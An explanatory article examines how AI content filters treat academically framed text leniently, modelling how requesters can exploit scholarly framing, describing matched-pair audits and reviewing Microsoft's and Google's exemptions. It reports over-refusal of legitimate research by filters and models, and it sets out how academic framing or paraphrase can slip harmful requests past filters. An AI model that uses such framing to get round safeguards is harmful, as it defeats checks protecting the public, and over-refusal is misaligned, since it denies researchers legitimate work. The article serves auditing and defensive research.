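# Lenient treatment of academic text in AI content filters, and the inconsistencies it creates

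## What a content filter does and where academic text gets lenient treatment

A content filter labels the text going into or coming out of a language model and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Companies that offer chatbots and AI agents run these filters around their models, often using a guardrail model, which is a separate, usually small, language model that does the labelling. The topic of a passage is a poor guide to its harm, because toxicologists, prosecutors and historians of fascism write about terrible things as part of their work. Filters therefore respond, by design or by accident, to the setting a text presents as well as to its content.

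A text's frame is the setting it gives for a request, such as a research project, a lesson or a legal case, as distinct from the thing asked for. An academic exemption is a rule, written down or learned from data, by which a filter treats content more leniently when the frame is scholarly, educational or scientific. These rules solve a real problem but also create a gap in the filter.

### The path of one request

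Suppose a biologist asks a commercial model to design peptides that bind to a cobra toxin. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes a request like this in a test of how AI agents handle biology. The request resembles ordinary antivenom research but contains the word "toxin".

An input filter reads the message first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the company's flagship model, describes a fast classifier that determines whether a conversation touches biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation goes to a slower guardrail model, the "safety reasoner", which places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk classes. The cobra request would presumably trigger the first stage and ideally pass the second. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also has a milder option. According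 to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic can respond to a classifier hit by adding instructions to the main model's system prompt (the standing text that precedes a conversation) to steer the answer without stopping it.

The main model comes next, and it is also trained to decline certain requests. If it answers, an output filter checks the answer. At OpenAI this is again the safety reasoner. In some higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers also monitors the numbers the model computes internally while it writes, and can pause the answer halfway for a separate check. Account-level review looks for patterns across conversations, such as repeated attempts at the same forbidden task, and can lead to a ban. It also affects the earlier layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk.

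All of this looks the same to users, because they get no answer. Wintermute and colleagues used the raw logs to separate the layers and found that provider-side filters caused most of the refusals. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of legitimate research tasks, and the model itself declined only 4%. The 4% figure probably understates the model's own caution, because the model can't decline requests that never reach it. Still, engineers can't tell which component to fix if a test records only "refused".

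### Four places where leniency enters

Lenient treatment is most visible in providers' written policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans breaking into computer systems but exempts security research on systems the user owns or has authorisation to test. Its section on surveillance allows for journalism and for legal research by courts, and its rule against impersonation exempts disclosed parody and fiction. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025, which sets out how its models should behave, allowed sensitive material such as gore "in appropriate contexts", according to thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Microsoft has comparable wording in a severity scale, and Google has it in a list of policy exceptions. Several of these clauses depend on facts such as whether a system's owner has consented, and a filter that processes only text can't verify a claim of consent.

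The second place where academic text can get lenient treatment is in the labels used to train a classifier. People or other models mark examples as safe or unsafe, and if they are lenient toward textbooks and papers, the classifier learns that leniency. The ratio of safe to unsafe examples can also make a filter more lenient, even if no policy document mentions it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open guardrail models trained on more than 1.19 million examples. Its developers started with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. When they doubled the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, the filter became more permissive and reclassified some borderline items from unsafe to safe.

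Third, the model may learn an unintended association. Text with citations and a methods section is mostly harmless, so a classifier that treats scholarly style as evidence of harmlessness will do well on ordinary data. To prevent a related error, the Qwen developers generated pairs of safe and unsafe requests with the same sentence pattern, so that the classifier could not base its classification on a harmless verb. Detecting an academic exemption requires different pairs, which present the same harmful content with and without academic framing.

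Learned associations may also make models more likely to refuse technical text. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and agent software, and those that refused more legitimate tasks also tended to refuse more tasks with a concealed hazard (a correlation of 0.91). They take this as a sign that refusals follow surface wording, which would mean that technical vocabulary made refusals more likely. The correlation could also arise because some providers are stricter about everything. Still, their interpretation is plausible because they hid the danger in attached data and left the obvious flag words out of the hazardous tasks.

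The fourth place is the user's account: both OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give vetted users less restrictive safeguards.

If one layer is lenient toward a harmful request, another may still block it. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two do not fail on the same inputs. Separate training works for errors specific to one dataset, but it seems less certain to work for an association between scholarly style and harmlessness, since both layers could learn that association from almost any large body of text.

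### Why exemptions exist

A history of propaganda has to quote propaganda. Philosophers of language distinguish using words to say something from mentioning them to say something about the words or whoever said them. A historian who quotes a slogan to analyze it is mentioning it, but a filter that matches phrases will find the slogan in the history book just as it would in a propaganda pamphlet.

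Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured what happens when a classifier fails to distinguish using harmful language from mentioning it. They name academic reporting, teaching and legal disclosure as settings where people must quote such language, but their data come from counterspeech, which is replies that push back against hate or misinformation online. They tested models on harmful statements paired with replies that quoted or echoed them. The best model, GPT-4, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and about 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked only to detect hate or misinformation, it wrongly flagged roughly 9% and 10% of the replies, respectively. It flagged 15.8% of the replies whose quotation it had misread as use, compared with 4.5% of those it had read correctly. Explaining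 the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. The models are long out of date, so the link between misreading a quotation and censoring the person who quotes it matters more than the specific rates.

The other reason for exemptions is over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) at Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, note that filters flag medical and legal discussion because it resembles harmful text. Over-refusal affects specialists more than other users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on Anthropic's filters, reports a false positive rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a much harder set written by experts.

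The figures are worse in biology. Wintermute and colleagues adapted 61 "Routine" tasks from published research and found refusal rates between 7% and 74%, depending on the model and the software around it. An agent may work through dozens of steps, and a single refusal can make the whole task fail. OpenAI concedes that its newest safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. With refusal rates this high, providers probably look for some way to let scholars' requests through.

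### Frames that change the harm and frames that change the look

Some framings change what a text can be used for. If a student asks why a wartime poster persuaded people, an answer about its imagery and audience is analysis and doesn't give anyone a usable poster. A filter should allow that answer and block a request for new propaganda, because the propaganda is more harmful.

Other academic frames change only the text around the harmful content. Adding an abstract and a few references to dangerous instructions does not make them less usable. If a filter blocks the instructions on their own but allows them with these additions, it is responding to the academic format.

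Symbols help to keep the two cases apart. Let *c* be the content, *x* and *y* two frames, *h(c, x)* the harm that the content can do in frame *x*, and *f(c, x)* the filter's verdict, allow or block. An exploitable inconsistency exists when

*h(c, x) = h(c, y)* but *f(c, x) ≠ f(c, y)*,

and a requester can get the lenient verdict by changing the frame alone. The poster case fails the first condition, so its two verdicts are no inconsistency at all.

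A filter that applied a single cut-off based only on harm would always give equally harmful texts the same verdict. If two such texts get different verdicts, something other than harm affected the filter's decision, and one verdict is wrong, though the difference alone doesn't show which. The lenient verdict is wrong if the content is dangerous. If the content is harmless, the strict verdict is wrong, and the filter has refused a request that it would have allowed with different wording.

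The definition above measures harm by what the text makes possible and leaves out the requester's account of themselves, because anyone can type a false one into a prompt. A defender of exemptions could reply that real researchers mention their research more often than criminals do, so the same text might carry less expected harm when the request states a research purpose. This argument has some merit, at least when the claim is hard to fake. In practice, the difficulty is that framing a request differently often produces a vaguer or more detailed answer, so a tester has to compare the answers before calling the harm equal.

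### Scoring a filter

Two rates describe how well a filter separates harmful from harmless. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items that it blocks. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it wrongly blocks. Youden's J is the first minus the second:

*J = TPR − FPR*

A filter that blocks every harmful item and no harmless ones scores 1. A filter that blocks at random scores 0, no matter how much it blocks. A filter scores below 0 if it blocks harmless items at a higher rate than harmful ones.

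In a hypothetical test of 50 harmful and 200 harmless items, a filter blocks 40 of the harmful items and 20 of the harmless ones, so TPR is 0.80, FPR is 0.10 and J is 0.70. Its owner then adds an academic exemption. The filter now blocks 38 harmful items and 6 harmless ones, so TPR is 0.76, FPR is 0.03 and J is 0.73, an apparent improvement. But when a tester puts the same 50 harmful items into scholarly frames, the filter blocks only 15. TPR drops to 0.30 and J to 0.27, although the filter itself hasn't changed since the exemption was added. J depends on the frames in the test set, and a test set of plainly worded harmful requests will make almost any exemption look worthwhile.

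Results for deployed models show a tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and allowing benign ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested OpenAI's safeguards with a set of both kinds. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, for a J of about 0.78. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 66.2% and allowed 99%, for a J of about 0.65. Astra separates the two groups better overall, but it refuses nearly five times as large a share of benign requests.

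A more capable filter can reduce either missed harm or false positives without increasing the other. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives on chemistry questions at the same level of robustness. The claim by Kumar and colleagues that a filter must lose usefulness or usability to let less harm through therefore seems too strong as a general rule. For a given filter, though, moving the threshold does reduce one error by increasing the other. J weights the two errors equally, which few providers would accept for biological weapons.

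Some systems score below zero on J when the Routine tasks count as harmless. In a test by Wintermute and colleagues, nearly every configuration refused these tasks more often than 46 "Red-Team" tasks that concealed a biosecurity hazard. The comparison is a little unfair, since the benchmark's designers say an ideal agent might refuse some Routine tasks, and finding the hidden hazards takes real skill in reading sequence and structure files. Even so, a safeguard that blocks published science more often than hidden hazards is hard to defend.

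### A label between safe and unsafe

Borderline academic text fits badly into a yes-or-no verdict, and the developers of Qwen3Guard added a third label, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on context or on whose policy applies. They did not ask people to mark such cases one by one. They split the training data in half and trained two models on the first half, one with a mix of examples that made it strict and one with a mix that made it loose. Both models then labelled the second half, and where they disagreed the item became controversial. The developers repeated the procedure with the halves swapped. (The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is inconsistent about the recipe: it links extra safe examples to a more permissive filter, then lists them as the ingredient of the strict model.)

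Whoever deploys the filter decides whether items with the middle label, "controversial", count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Which mode scores better depends on the test set. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the largest version had an F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms, of 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On another set, Aegis, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two sets evidently drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places, so a single fixed verdict on controversial items would have scored worse on one of them.

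The third label, "controversial", is attractive for academic text because a school and a public chatbot can run the same filter with different settings. But it may not catch a harmful request written in scholarly prose. An item is labeled controversial only when the strict and loose models disagree, and both learned from the same examples. If both learned from those examples that scholarly prose is harmless, they will both label the request "safe".

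## Why lenient treatment attracts imitation and how testers measure the gap

A filter that is lenient toward scholarly prose gives everyone, including people with harmful requests, a reason to write that way. How much harm gets through depends on how many of the people with harmful requests do it. Computer scientists call the study of this kind of behaviour strategic classification.

### When copying a feature pays

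*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. A school could select pupils by the number of books in their homes, and this would work until parents heard about it and filled their attics with unread books. The correlation is real, but parents can buy books without changing anything about the child.

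Hardt and colleagues model this as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. A player called Contestant sees the classifier and may change the input from *x* to *y* at a cost *k(x, y)*. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2. Contestant therefore ends up with the verdict

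*max f(y)*, over all *y* with *k(x, y) < 2*,

which is the best verdict within affordable reach. Jury scores a point only if this verdict is right for the original input.

Claiming a research purpose takes only a sentence or two. If a harmful text does the same damage however the request is framed, a requester who knows the filter can use whichever framing it treats most leniently. The strict rule for plain requests then stops only people who don't know about the research exemption or don't bother to use it.

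Some changes that help a message pass a filter also defeat its purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews, where a spammer can remove a link to malware but then has no reason to send the message. Similarly, someone who wants new propaganda gains little from a frame that yields only an analysis of an old poster. An exemption for frames that really change the answer is therefore hard to exploit.

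Providers could keep their exemptions secret, but information leaks, and outsiders can often work out a classifier's rules from its verdicts, which chatbot users see constantly. Scholarly style has also affected real models. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language* (Ge et al., 2025) reported that scientific language increased biased output in several models of that time.

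### What imitation does to an exemption

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot receives 100,000 requests. Of these, 10,000 have an academic frame, and 50 of those are harmful. The other 90,000 are plain, and 1,800 of them are harmful. The filter blocks 90% of harmful plain requests but only 40% of harmful academic ones. It also wrongly blocks 5% of harmless plain requests and 1% of harmless academic ones.

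At first the exemption seems worthwhile because it avoids about 398 wrongful blocks while letting through 25 more harmful requests. The filter passes 210 harmful requests, 180 plain and 30 academic, compared with 185 if the owner applied the strict rule to everything.

Then 900 of the people making harmful plain requests adopt the academic frame, which raises each request's chance of getting through from 10% to 60%. The filter now passes 90 harmful plain requests and 570 harmful academic ones. The strict rule would still pass 185 harmful requests in total, because it ignores the frame.

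| | Harmful requests that pass | Harmless requests that the filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One strict rule | 185 | about 4,908 |
| Exemption, no imitation | 210 | about 4,510 |
| Exemption, 900 imitators | 660 | about 4,510 |

Before the imitation, 0.5% of academic requests were harmful, compared with 2% of plain ones, so academic framing was evidence that a request was harmless. Afterwards, 8.7% of academic requests and about 1% of plain ones were harmful, so the lenient rule applied to the more dangerous group. A model trained on such traffic might learn to distrust people who say they are researchers.

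Each imitator adds half a harmful request to the expected total. Once about 750 people have switched, the extra harmful requests the exemption lets through outnumber the wrongful blocks it prevents. If the harmful requests concern biological weapons, the exemption stops being worthwhile long before that.

The figure of 900 is arbitrary. In the game that Hardt and colleagues describe, everyone who gains from switching does so, and if all 1,800 switched, 1,110 harmful requests would pass. Real requesters know less about the filter, so 1,110 is closer to a worst case. Harmless users also have a reason to claim a research purpose, since it cuts their risk of a wrongful block from 5% to 1%. If everyone did this, the lenient filter would apply to all traffic.

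An owner who can only adjust the classifier has to give an easily faked feature less weight or drop it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, point out that this hurts honest people, here the senders of the 398 harmless academic requests. They propose checking some claims and penalising false ones. In one example, a loan applicant can overstate assets at a cost of 0.2 or earn a genuine credential at a cost of 0.6, and getting caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than getting accepted. If the lender detects 5% of false claims, faking has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If the lender detects 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

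A text-only filter can't make such checks, so faking a research claim still takes almost no effort. More checking isn't always better, because checks lead to some false accusations. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, people are best off with just enough checking to deter faking.

### Two comparisons in a matched-pair audit

To do this calculation for a real filter, its owner needs to know how often the filter blocks the same content in different frames. Academic and plain requests in ordinary traffic differ in content as well as framing, so they don't provide this rate. A matched-pair audit measures it with two comparisons.

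In the frame comparison, the tester presents the same content in different frames. For the harm comparison, the tester varies the harm but not the frame, and could pair a request to analyse an old propaganda poster with a request for a new one, both framed as schoolwork.

The frame comparison can't detect a filter that ignores harm. For example, filters that block everything or nothing treat all frames alike. The harm comparison can miss the exemption if the tester runs it in only one frame, since J depends on the frame. In the invented example, J is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 for plain requests and 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39 for academic ones.

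The frame comparison also needs both harmful and harmless content. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 1,000 harmless prompts, with and without a statement that the user worked in law. Three refused significantly more often with the statement, which is bad for lawyers. But the experiment included no harmful prompts, so it can't show whether the models became more cautious about everything or just worse at telling harmful from harmless.

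*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) examines whether cues about testing change models' behaviour in English and five Indic languages, using 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts under every cue. In biology, *RefusalBench* (2026) reports current models' true positive rate, false positive rate and Youden's J, which is the first rate minus the second.

Good pairs for the harm comparison are hard to write. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenSafeIntent* that if benign and malicious prompts come from separate sources, the malicious ones may be more technical and the benign ones easier, so a model's behaviour may differ for reasons unrelated to harm. Their benchmark has 115 sets, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four people reviewed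 the results.

GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave safe answers at similar rates overall, but matching showed that GPT-5.4 more often answered all three versions of the same task safely.

A drawback of using *OpenSafeIntent* to audit academic exemptions is that its versions of a request differ in the user's apparent intent, which a requester can misstate. A cleaner test would vary what the request would produce, as with the two posters.

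### McNemar's test

In an invented example, a tester sends a filter 200 harmful requests, each in a plain version and an academic version. The filter gives both versions the same verdict in 160 pairs, blocks only the plain version in 30, and blocks only the academic version in 10. Some verdicts would probably change with any rewording, so the tester needs to know whether the 30-to-10 split is more uneven than chance would explain.

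McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the verdict changed. If *m* is the number of pairs where the filter blocks only the plain version and *n* the number where it blocks only the academic version, the test statistic is

*(m − n)² / (m + n)* = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10.

If neither frame had an advantage, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Forty tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 about twice in a thousand tries, so *p* is about 0.002 and chance is a poor explanation.

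The test is sensitive because it compares two versions of the same request. Suppose the filter blocked both versions in 100 of the 160 unchanged pairs, so that it blocked 65% of plain requests and 55% of academic ones overall. A test that treated these as two unrelated groups of 200 requests would give weaker evidence of a gap, with a *p* of about 0.04, because it would count the differences between requests as noise.

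A small *p* doesn't mean a large gap, so testers should report both. Here the gap is 20 requests out of 200, or 10 percentage points. With 2,000 pairs and the same 40 changed verdicts, McNemar's statistic would still be 10, but the gap would be one percentage point. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals of the same 100 prompts in English and Somali, reports the result of McNemar's test and a confidence interval for the gap.

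*SomaliBench Eval* uses the exact version of the test, which computes the coin-toss probability directly. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) advises against the exact version because it misses too many real differences. The paper prefers the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided *p*. Across the paper's 9,595 scenarios, the mid-*p* version's false alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5%. The choice hardly matters for the 30-to-10 split (0.0022 for exact, 0.0015 for mid-*p*), but it matters more when few verdicts change, as with a model that almost never refuses.

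An audit usually covers several models and frames, so it involves many tests. Among 24 tests of frames that have no effect, about one will have a *p*-value below 0.05 by chance. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* and Kucherenko and colleagues both account for this with a Holm correction, which requires smaller *p*-values when there are more tests.

McNemar's test can also understate the security problem. If the filter had blocked only the plain version in 20 pairs and only the academic version in another 20, the statistic would be zero, but someone who tried both versions of each request could get all 40 harmful requests through. Account-level review makes second attempts riskier but not impossible. The tester should therefore also report the total number of harmful requests whose verdict changed between versions.

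### Length, formality and other false leads

An academic frame usually makes a request longer and more formal, and either change could affect the filter's verdict. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) found that language models learned from examples in a prompt to use text length as a cue to the correct label. On one dataset, they did so even when the classes differed in length by as few as three tokens (word fragments). Guardrail models learn mainly through training, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but they could plausibly learn the same bias.

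The risk is greatest when a tester takes plain requests from one benchmark and academic-looking ones from another. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) compared five safety benchmarks and found median prompt lengths of 55 to 136 characters in three and more than 700 in the other two.

Even rewording that preserves the meaning can change a verdict. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, gave six guardrail models several paraphrases of the same answers. Among answers that a model had confidently labelled unsafe, at least one paraphrase reversed the label in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Among confidently safe answers, the figure was below 1%. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning, so some reversals may come from bad paraphrases. Still, in an audit of harmful content, an academic version of a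 blocked text may pass because of the rewording rather than the academic frame.

The best way to tell whether a filter is responding to academic framing or to length and tone is to add a third version of each request. This version has the same length and formality as the academic one but uses a frame that no exemption covers, such as routine office correspondence. If the filter passes the office version as often as the academic one, it is probably responding to length or tone. If it passes the academic version more often, an academic exemption is the likelier explanation. Testing several wordings of each frame makes it less likely that one odd phrase decides the result.

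Testers can also create a gap through their choice of requests. If they use only harmful requests that the filter already blocks, any verdict that changes must become more lenient. A split of 30 to 0 would then look like strong evidence of leniency even if the filter's verdicts were partly random and the academic frame had no effect. Testers should choose requests by how harmful they are before seeing any verdicts, and run some identical requests twice to measure the randomness. Kucherenko and colleagues reduced this randomness by setting the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next token at every step.

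## Microsoft's severity scale and Google's policy exceptions

A provider's published rules can help auditors decide where to look for gaps before they run a matched-pair audit to see how the filter behaves. Microsoft and Google both make allowances for scholarly material. Microsoft builds them into the labels its classifier assigns, while Google only reserves the right to make exceptions.

### Four categories and four levels

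Companies can run AI models, including OpenAI's, on Microsoft's cloud platform, Foundry. Its content filter checks prompts and answers for four categories of harm: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In each category, Microsoft grades text as safe, low, medium or high. A war novel, for example, might be safe for sexual content and low for violence.

Microsoft includes the academic exemption in its definition of "safe". Text can contain hateful, sexual or violent terms and still count as safe if it uses them in a context such as education, history, medicine or science. For self-harm, Microsoft's examples include education and medicine but not history or science. The filter labels safe text but never blocks it, and no customer setting changes this.

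The exemption's wording covers sensitive *terms*, so it doesn't apply to everything in a journal. Instructions for violence against a person count as medium severity, and the scale makes no exception for scientific papers. As written, the exemption mostly follows the distinction between using harmful language and mentioning it.

One clause in Microsoft's severity scale depends on the setting alone. It rates the glorification of Nazi symbols as high "outside of historical, educational, or artistic settings" and gives no level for glorification inside them. If the classifier learned this literally, the same praise could get a milder label in something that looks like a lesson. People could exploit that inconsistency if the milder label fell below the customer's threshold.

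### What each threshold blocks

Customers choose a threshold for each category, and the filter blocks everything at or above it. The default is medium for all four categories, so the filter blocks medium and high content. Microsoft uses this default for both prompts and answers, across text, vision, image and audio models. When the filter blocks something, the customer's software receives an error that names the category.

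Part of Microsoft's documentation reverses the labels for its filter thresholds, which could mislead anyone who changes the default. Microsoft calls the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high threshold "most restrictive", and repeats these descriptions in an overview of the same controls. But the low threshold flags low-, medium- and high-severity content, while the high threshold flags only high-severity content. Microsoft's older guide, *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, calls filtering all three levels the "strictest" configuration. "Low" is also the stricter setting in Microsoft's tools for Windows apps.

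The descriptions are almost certainly reversed. A hospital that relied on them to get the most protection would choose "high", the weakest filter available without Microsoft's approval to turn filtering off.

Here is what the definitions imply for several kinds of material, assuming that the classifier follows them exactly and that no other category triggers a block:

| Material | Category and level | Low threshold | Medium threshold (default) | High threshold |
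|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent terms in science teaching | Violence, safe | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Slurs in a research paper | Hate, low | Block | Pass | Pass |
| A medical diagnosis with sexual terms | Sexual, low | Block | Pass | Pass |
| A historical reference to genocide, without endorsement | Violence, medium | Block | Block | Pass |
| Holocaust denial | Hate, medium | Block | Block | Pass |
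| Information on a terrorist group's leaders | Violence, high | Block | Block | Block |

At the default setting, a linguist can submit a paper full of quoted slurs, but a historian who mentions the Holocaust gets an error, although neither scholar endorses the material. The historian's text has the same severity rating as Holocaust denial, though the two fall in different categories. A neutral reference to a terrorist group is rated medium, but Microsoft lists information about such a group's leaders and members under high, so a political scientist's plain biographical article about one of them could fail at every threshold.

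Microsoft's *Transparency Note*, which describes the limits of its content safety service, suggests stricter settings for children's games than for adult ones. A school might reasonably apply the same logic and choose the low threshold for its chatbot. The filter would then block dictionary entries and research papers that quote slurs, even though a school is an educational setting.

### Why moving the threshold doesn't help

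A museum could raise its violence threshold to high and leave hate at medium, so that its chatbot could discuss the Holocaust while still blocking denial. But the higher threshold would also let through all other medium-level violent content, which includes instructions for attacking individuals. Microsoft's sample sentence for that level is advice on getting away with murder. The main model might refuse to give such advice, but the museum would have lost the filter as a second check.

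Suppose a tester collects 100 passages at the medium violence level, half of them neutral historical references to genocide and half instructions for hurting someone. A classifier that follows the definitions perfectly blocks all 100 at the low or medium threshold, so TPR and FPR are both 1. At the high threshold it blocks none, so both rates are 0. Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR, is therefore 0 at all three thresholds.

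The problem is the scale itself, which puts the history and the instructions at the same severity level. A customer would need another tool to separate them. Microsoft suggests considering a custom content policy for educational, medical or creative material, so it seems to accept that the standard levels won't suit everyone.

The hate scale has a similar overlap, since its low level includes both slurs in research papers and what Microsoft calls general hate speech. That level also includes text that protects or speaks well of an identity group, yet Microsoft's sample sentence for "safe" is a statement that police should not kill or mistreat Black people, which is surely protective.

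The violence category has the same ambiguity. Microsoft lists "history" as a safe context but rates a historical reference to genocide as medium severity. Perhaps the more specific rule takes precedence, though Microsoft doesn't say so. The classifier's behaviour depends on how the people who labelled its training data resolved such conflicts.

### What is known about the classifier's behaviour

A filter that followed the scale exactly would stop most chatbots from answering a pupil's question about the Holocaust. Customers would complain quickly, so the deployed classifier is probably more lenient than the definitions. We know of no independent test of the classifier on scholarly text, though one may well exist.

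Microsoft warns in its *Transparency Note* that the service might be unable to analyse content in context, and says that no single estimate of accuracy applies to all uses. It recommends that customers test the service on their own data and have people review its decisions.

The service's input limit could be part of the difficulty. In 2024, the standalone version accepted at most 1,000 characters per call, or about 160 words. A publisher checking an 8,000-word chapter would have had to send about 50 pieces, and few would have included any sign of what kind of book they came from. An exemption for historical context doesn't help much if the classifier receives a paragraph about a massacre without the rest of the chapter.

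On Microsoft's support forum, Müller and Salam (2025) discussed a filter that blocked clinical psychology transcripts under the self-harm category. Microsoft's low severity level includes personal experiences of self-harm, and its medium level includes wishes and personal experiences about self-harm or suicide. A therapy transcript could easily contain both, so the default filter might be working as defined when it blocks one, despite the medical setting.

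In a more puzzling case, Bell (2026) reported in *Azure OpenAI API* that his organisation's filters blocked a prompt despite being set to block only high-risk content. He could find nothing high-risk in the prompt, and the filters still blocked it after he removed everything doubtful. Neither complaint includes text that outsiders can check, and people rarely post on support forums about correct verdicts, so the complaints can't establish an error rate.

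A proper test would be fairly easy to run because Microsoft's filter returns severity labels as well as blocking decisions. A tester could see whether an academic frame lowered a passage's label from high to medium, even if the filter blocked both versions. An audit that recorded only "block" or "pass" would miss that change.

Microsoft advises customers who get an unexpected severity level to check whether educational, historical or fictional context is missing. This is sensible advice for a publisher whose paragraph was checked without the rest of its chapter, but it also implies that adding context can change the label, whether or not the context is true.

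### Google's one-sentence exception

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers generative AI in the Google products that refer to it. Its prohibitions range from malware and hate speech to instructions for making illegal substances. In the last sentence, Google says it may make exceptions for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations", or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harms.

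The 2023 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* allowed exceptions for the same four purposes, but only for sexually explicit content. Since the update of 17 December 2024, Google may make an exception to any prohibition in the policy.

The 2024 update made the exception broader but less certain. The 2023 ban on sexually explicit content excluded educational material, so it did not apply to an anatomy teacher. Under the 2024 wording, Google "may" make an exception for her. She probably loses little in practice, because the new policy gives pornography as its example of sexually explicit content. Google may now also make an exception for a historian of terrorism, who had none before.

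Taken literally, the sentence allowing exceptions applies even to the ban on content related to child sexual abuse. Google surely doesn't intend to permit such material, but it doesn't state that any prohibition is absolute.

Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says that the update introduces no new policies and doesn't alter enforcement, but also that it adds language allowing exceptions. These statements are hard to reconcile, though perhaps Google was already making exceptions informally and decided to write the practice down. The announcement lists educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses, while the policy mentions neither journalism nor academic work by name, so a reporter or a literary scholar would find the announcement more reassuring.

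The policy doesn't specify who decides on an exception or what evidence a user should provide. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect misuse, notifies people of confirmed violations, and may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders. Users can appeal a restriction. The page doesn't mention the exception or describe a way to request one before or after a filter blocks a prompt.

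It is also unclear whether the automated filter applies the exception. If the classifier has learned it, scholarly framing could immediately change the filter's decision, whether or not the user is honest. If only human reviewers apply it, the filter may still block a historian's prompt, and the exception would only protect her account. Google might also use the exception mainly as legal protection, so that it doesn't have to punish a museum that technically breaks the policy.

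A scholar whose prompt is blocked has to be careful about trying again, because Google's policy bans attempts to circumvent safety filters. If she rewords the prompt to explain her research, she could look much like someone inventing a research purpose.

### YouTube's older and more detailed rule

The four grounds in Google's policy match a rule at YouTube, which Google owns. YouTube calls the rule EDSA, for "educational, documentary, scientific or artistic", and explained it in September 2020 in *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content*. Google doesn't credit YouTube, but the wording very likely came from there, since the same four words appear in the same order.

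YouTube's rule is far more specific than Google's sentence. A reviewer first decides whether a video violates the site's guidelines and, if it does, whether it has enough context for an exception. YouTube looks for basic facts about what the video shows, criticism of or opposition to the views in it, or a warning against imitating it. To qualify, a documentary on the Second World War that includes speeches by Nazi leaders must provide historical context and not aim to support the leaders' views.

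YouTube also considers where the context appears. Titles and descriptions can count, but for hate speech, graphic violence and other high-risk material, YouTube wants the context in the picture or sound so that viewers still get it if another website embeds the video.

YouTube says that footage from a conference or a news broadcast isn't automatically exempt, because the context provided has to make the educational intent clear. Telling viewers not to try something at home may also not be enough without an explanation of the danger. These requirements make it harder to get leniency by adding a label to otherwise unchanged material.

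YouTube also lists content that it may not allow even with added context. The list includes instructions for building bombs meant to injure people, manufacturing firearms, self-harm and compromising personal data. Context would not change the harm this content can do.

The wording of YouTube's rule has loosened over time, and the rule itself may have too. In what appears to be an older version of its help page, YouTube said that its content reviewers assess exceptions and that the listed content "doesn't get" them. By July 2026, YouTube had changed "our content reviewers" to "we" and "doesn't get" to "may not get". Saumyaa Naidu of Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to companies' terms, reports in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (2025) that YouTube also added public-interest material, such as parliamentary proceedings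 and campaign speeches, to its exceptions in December 2025.

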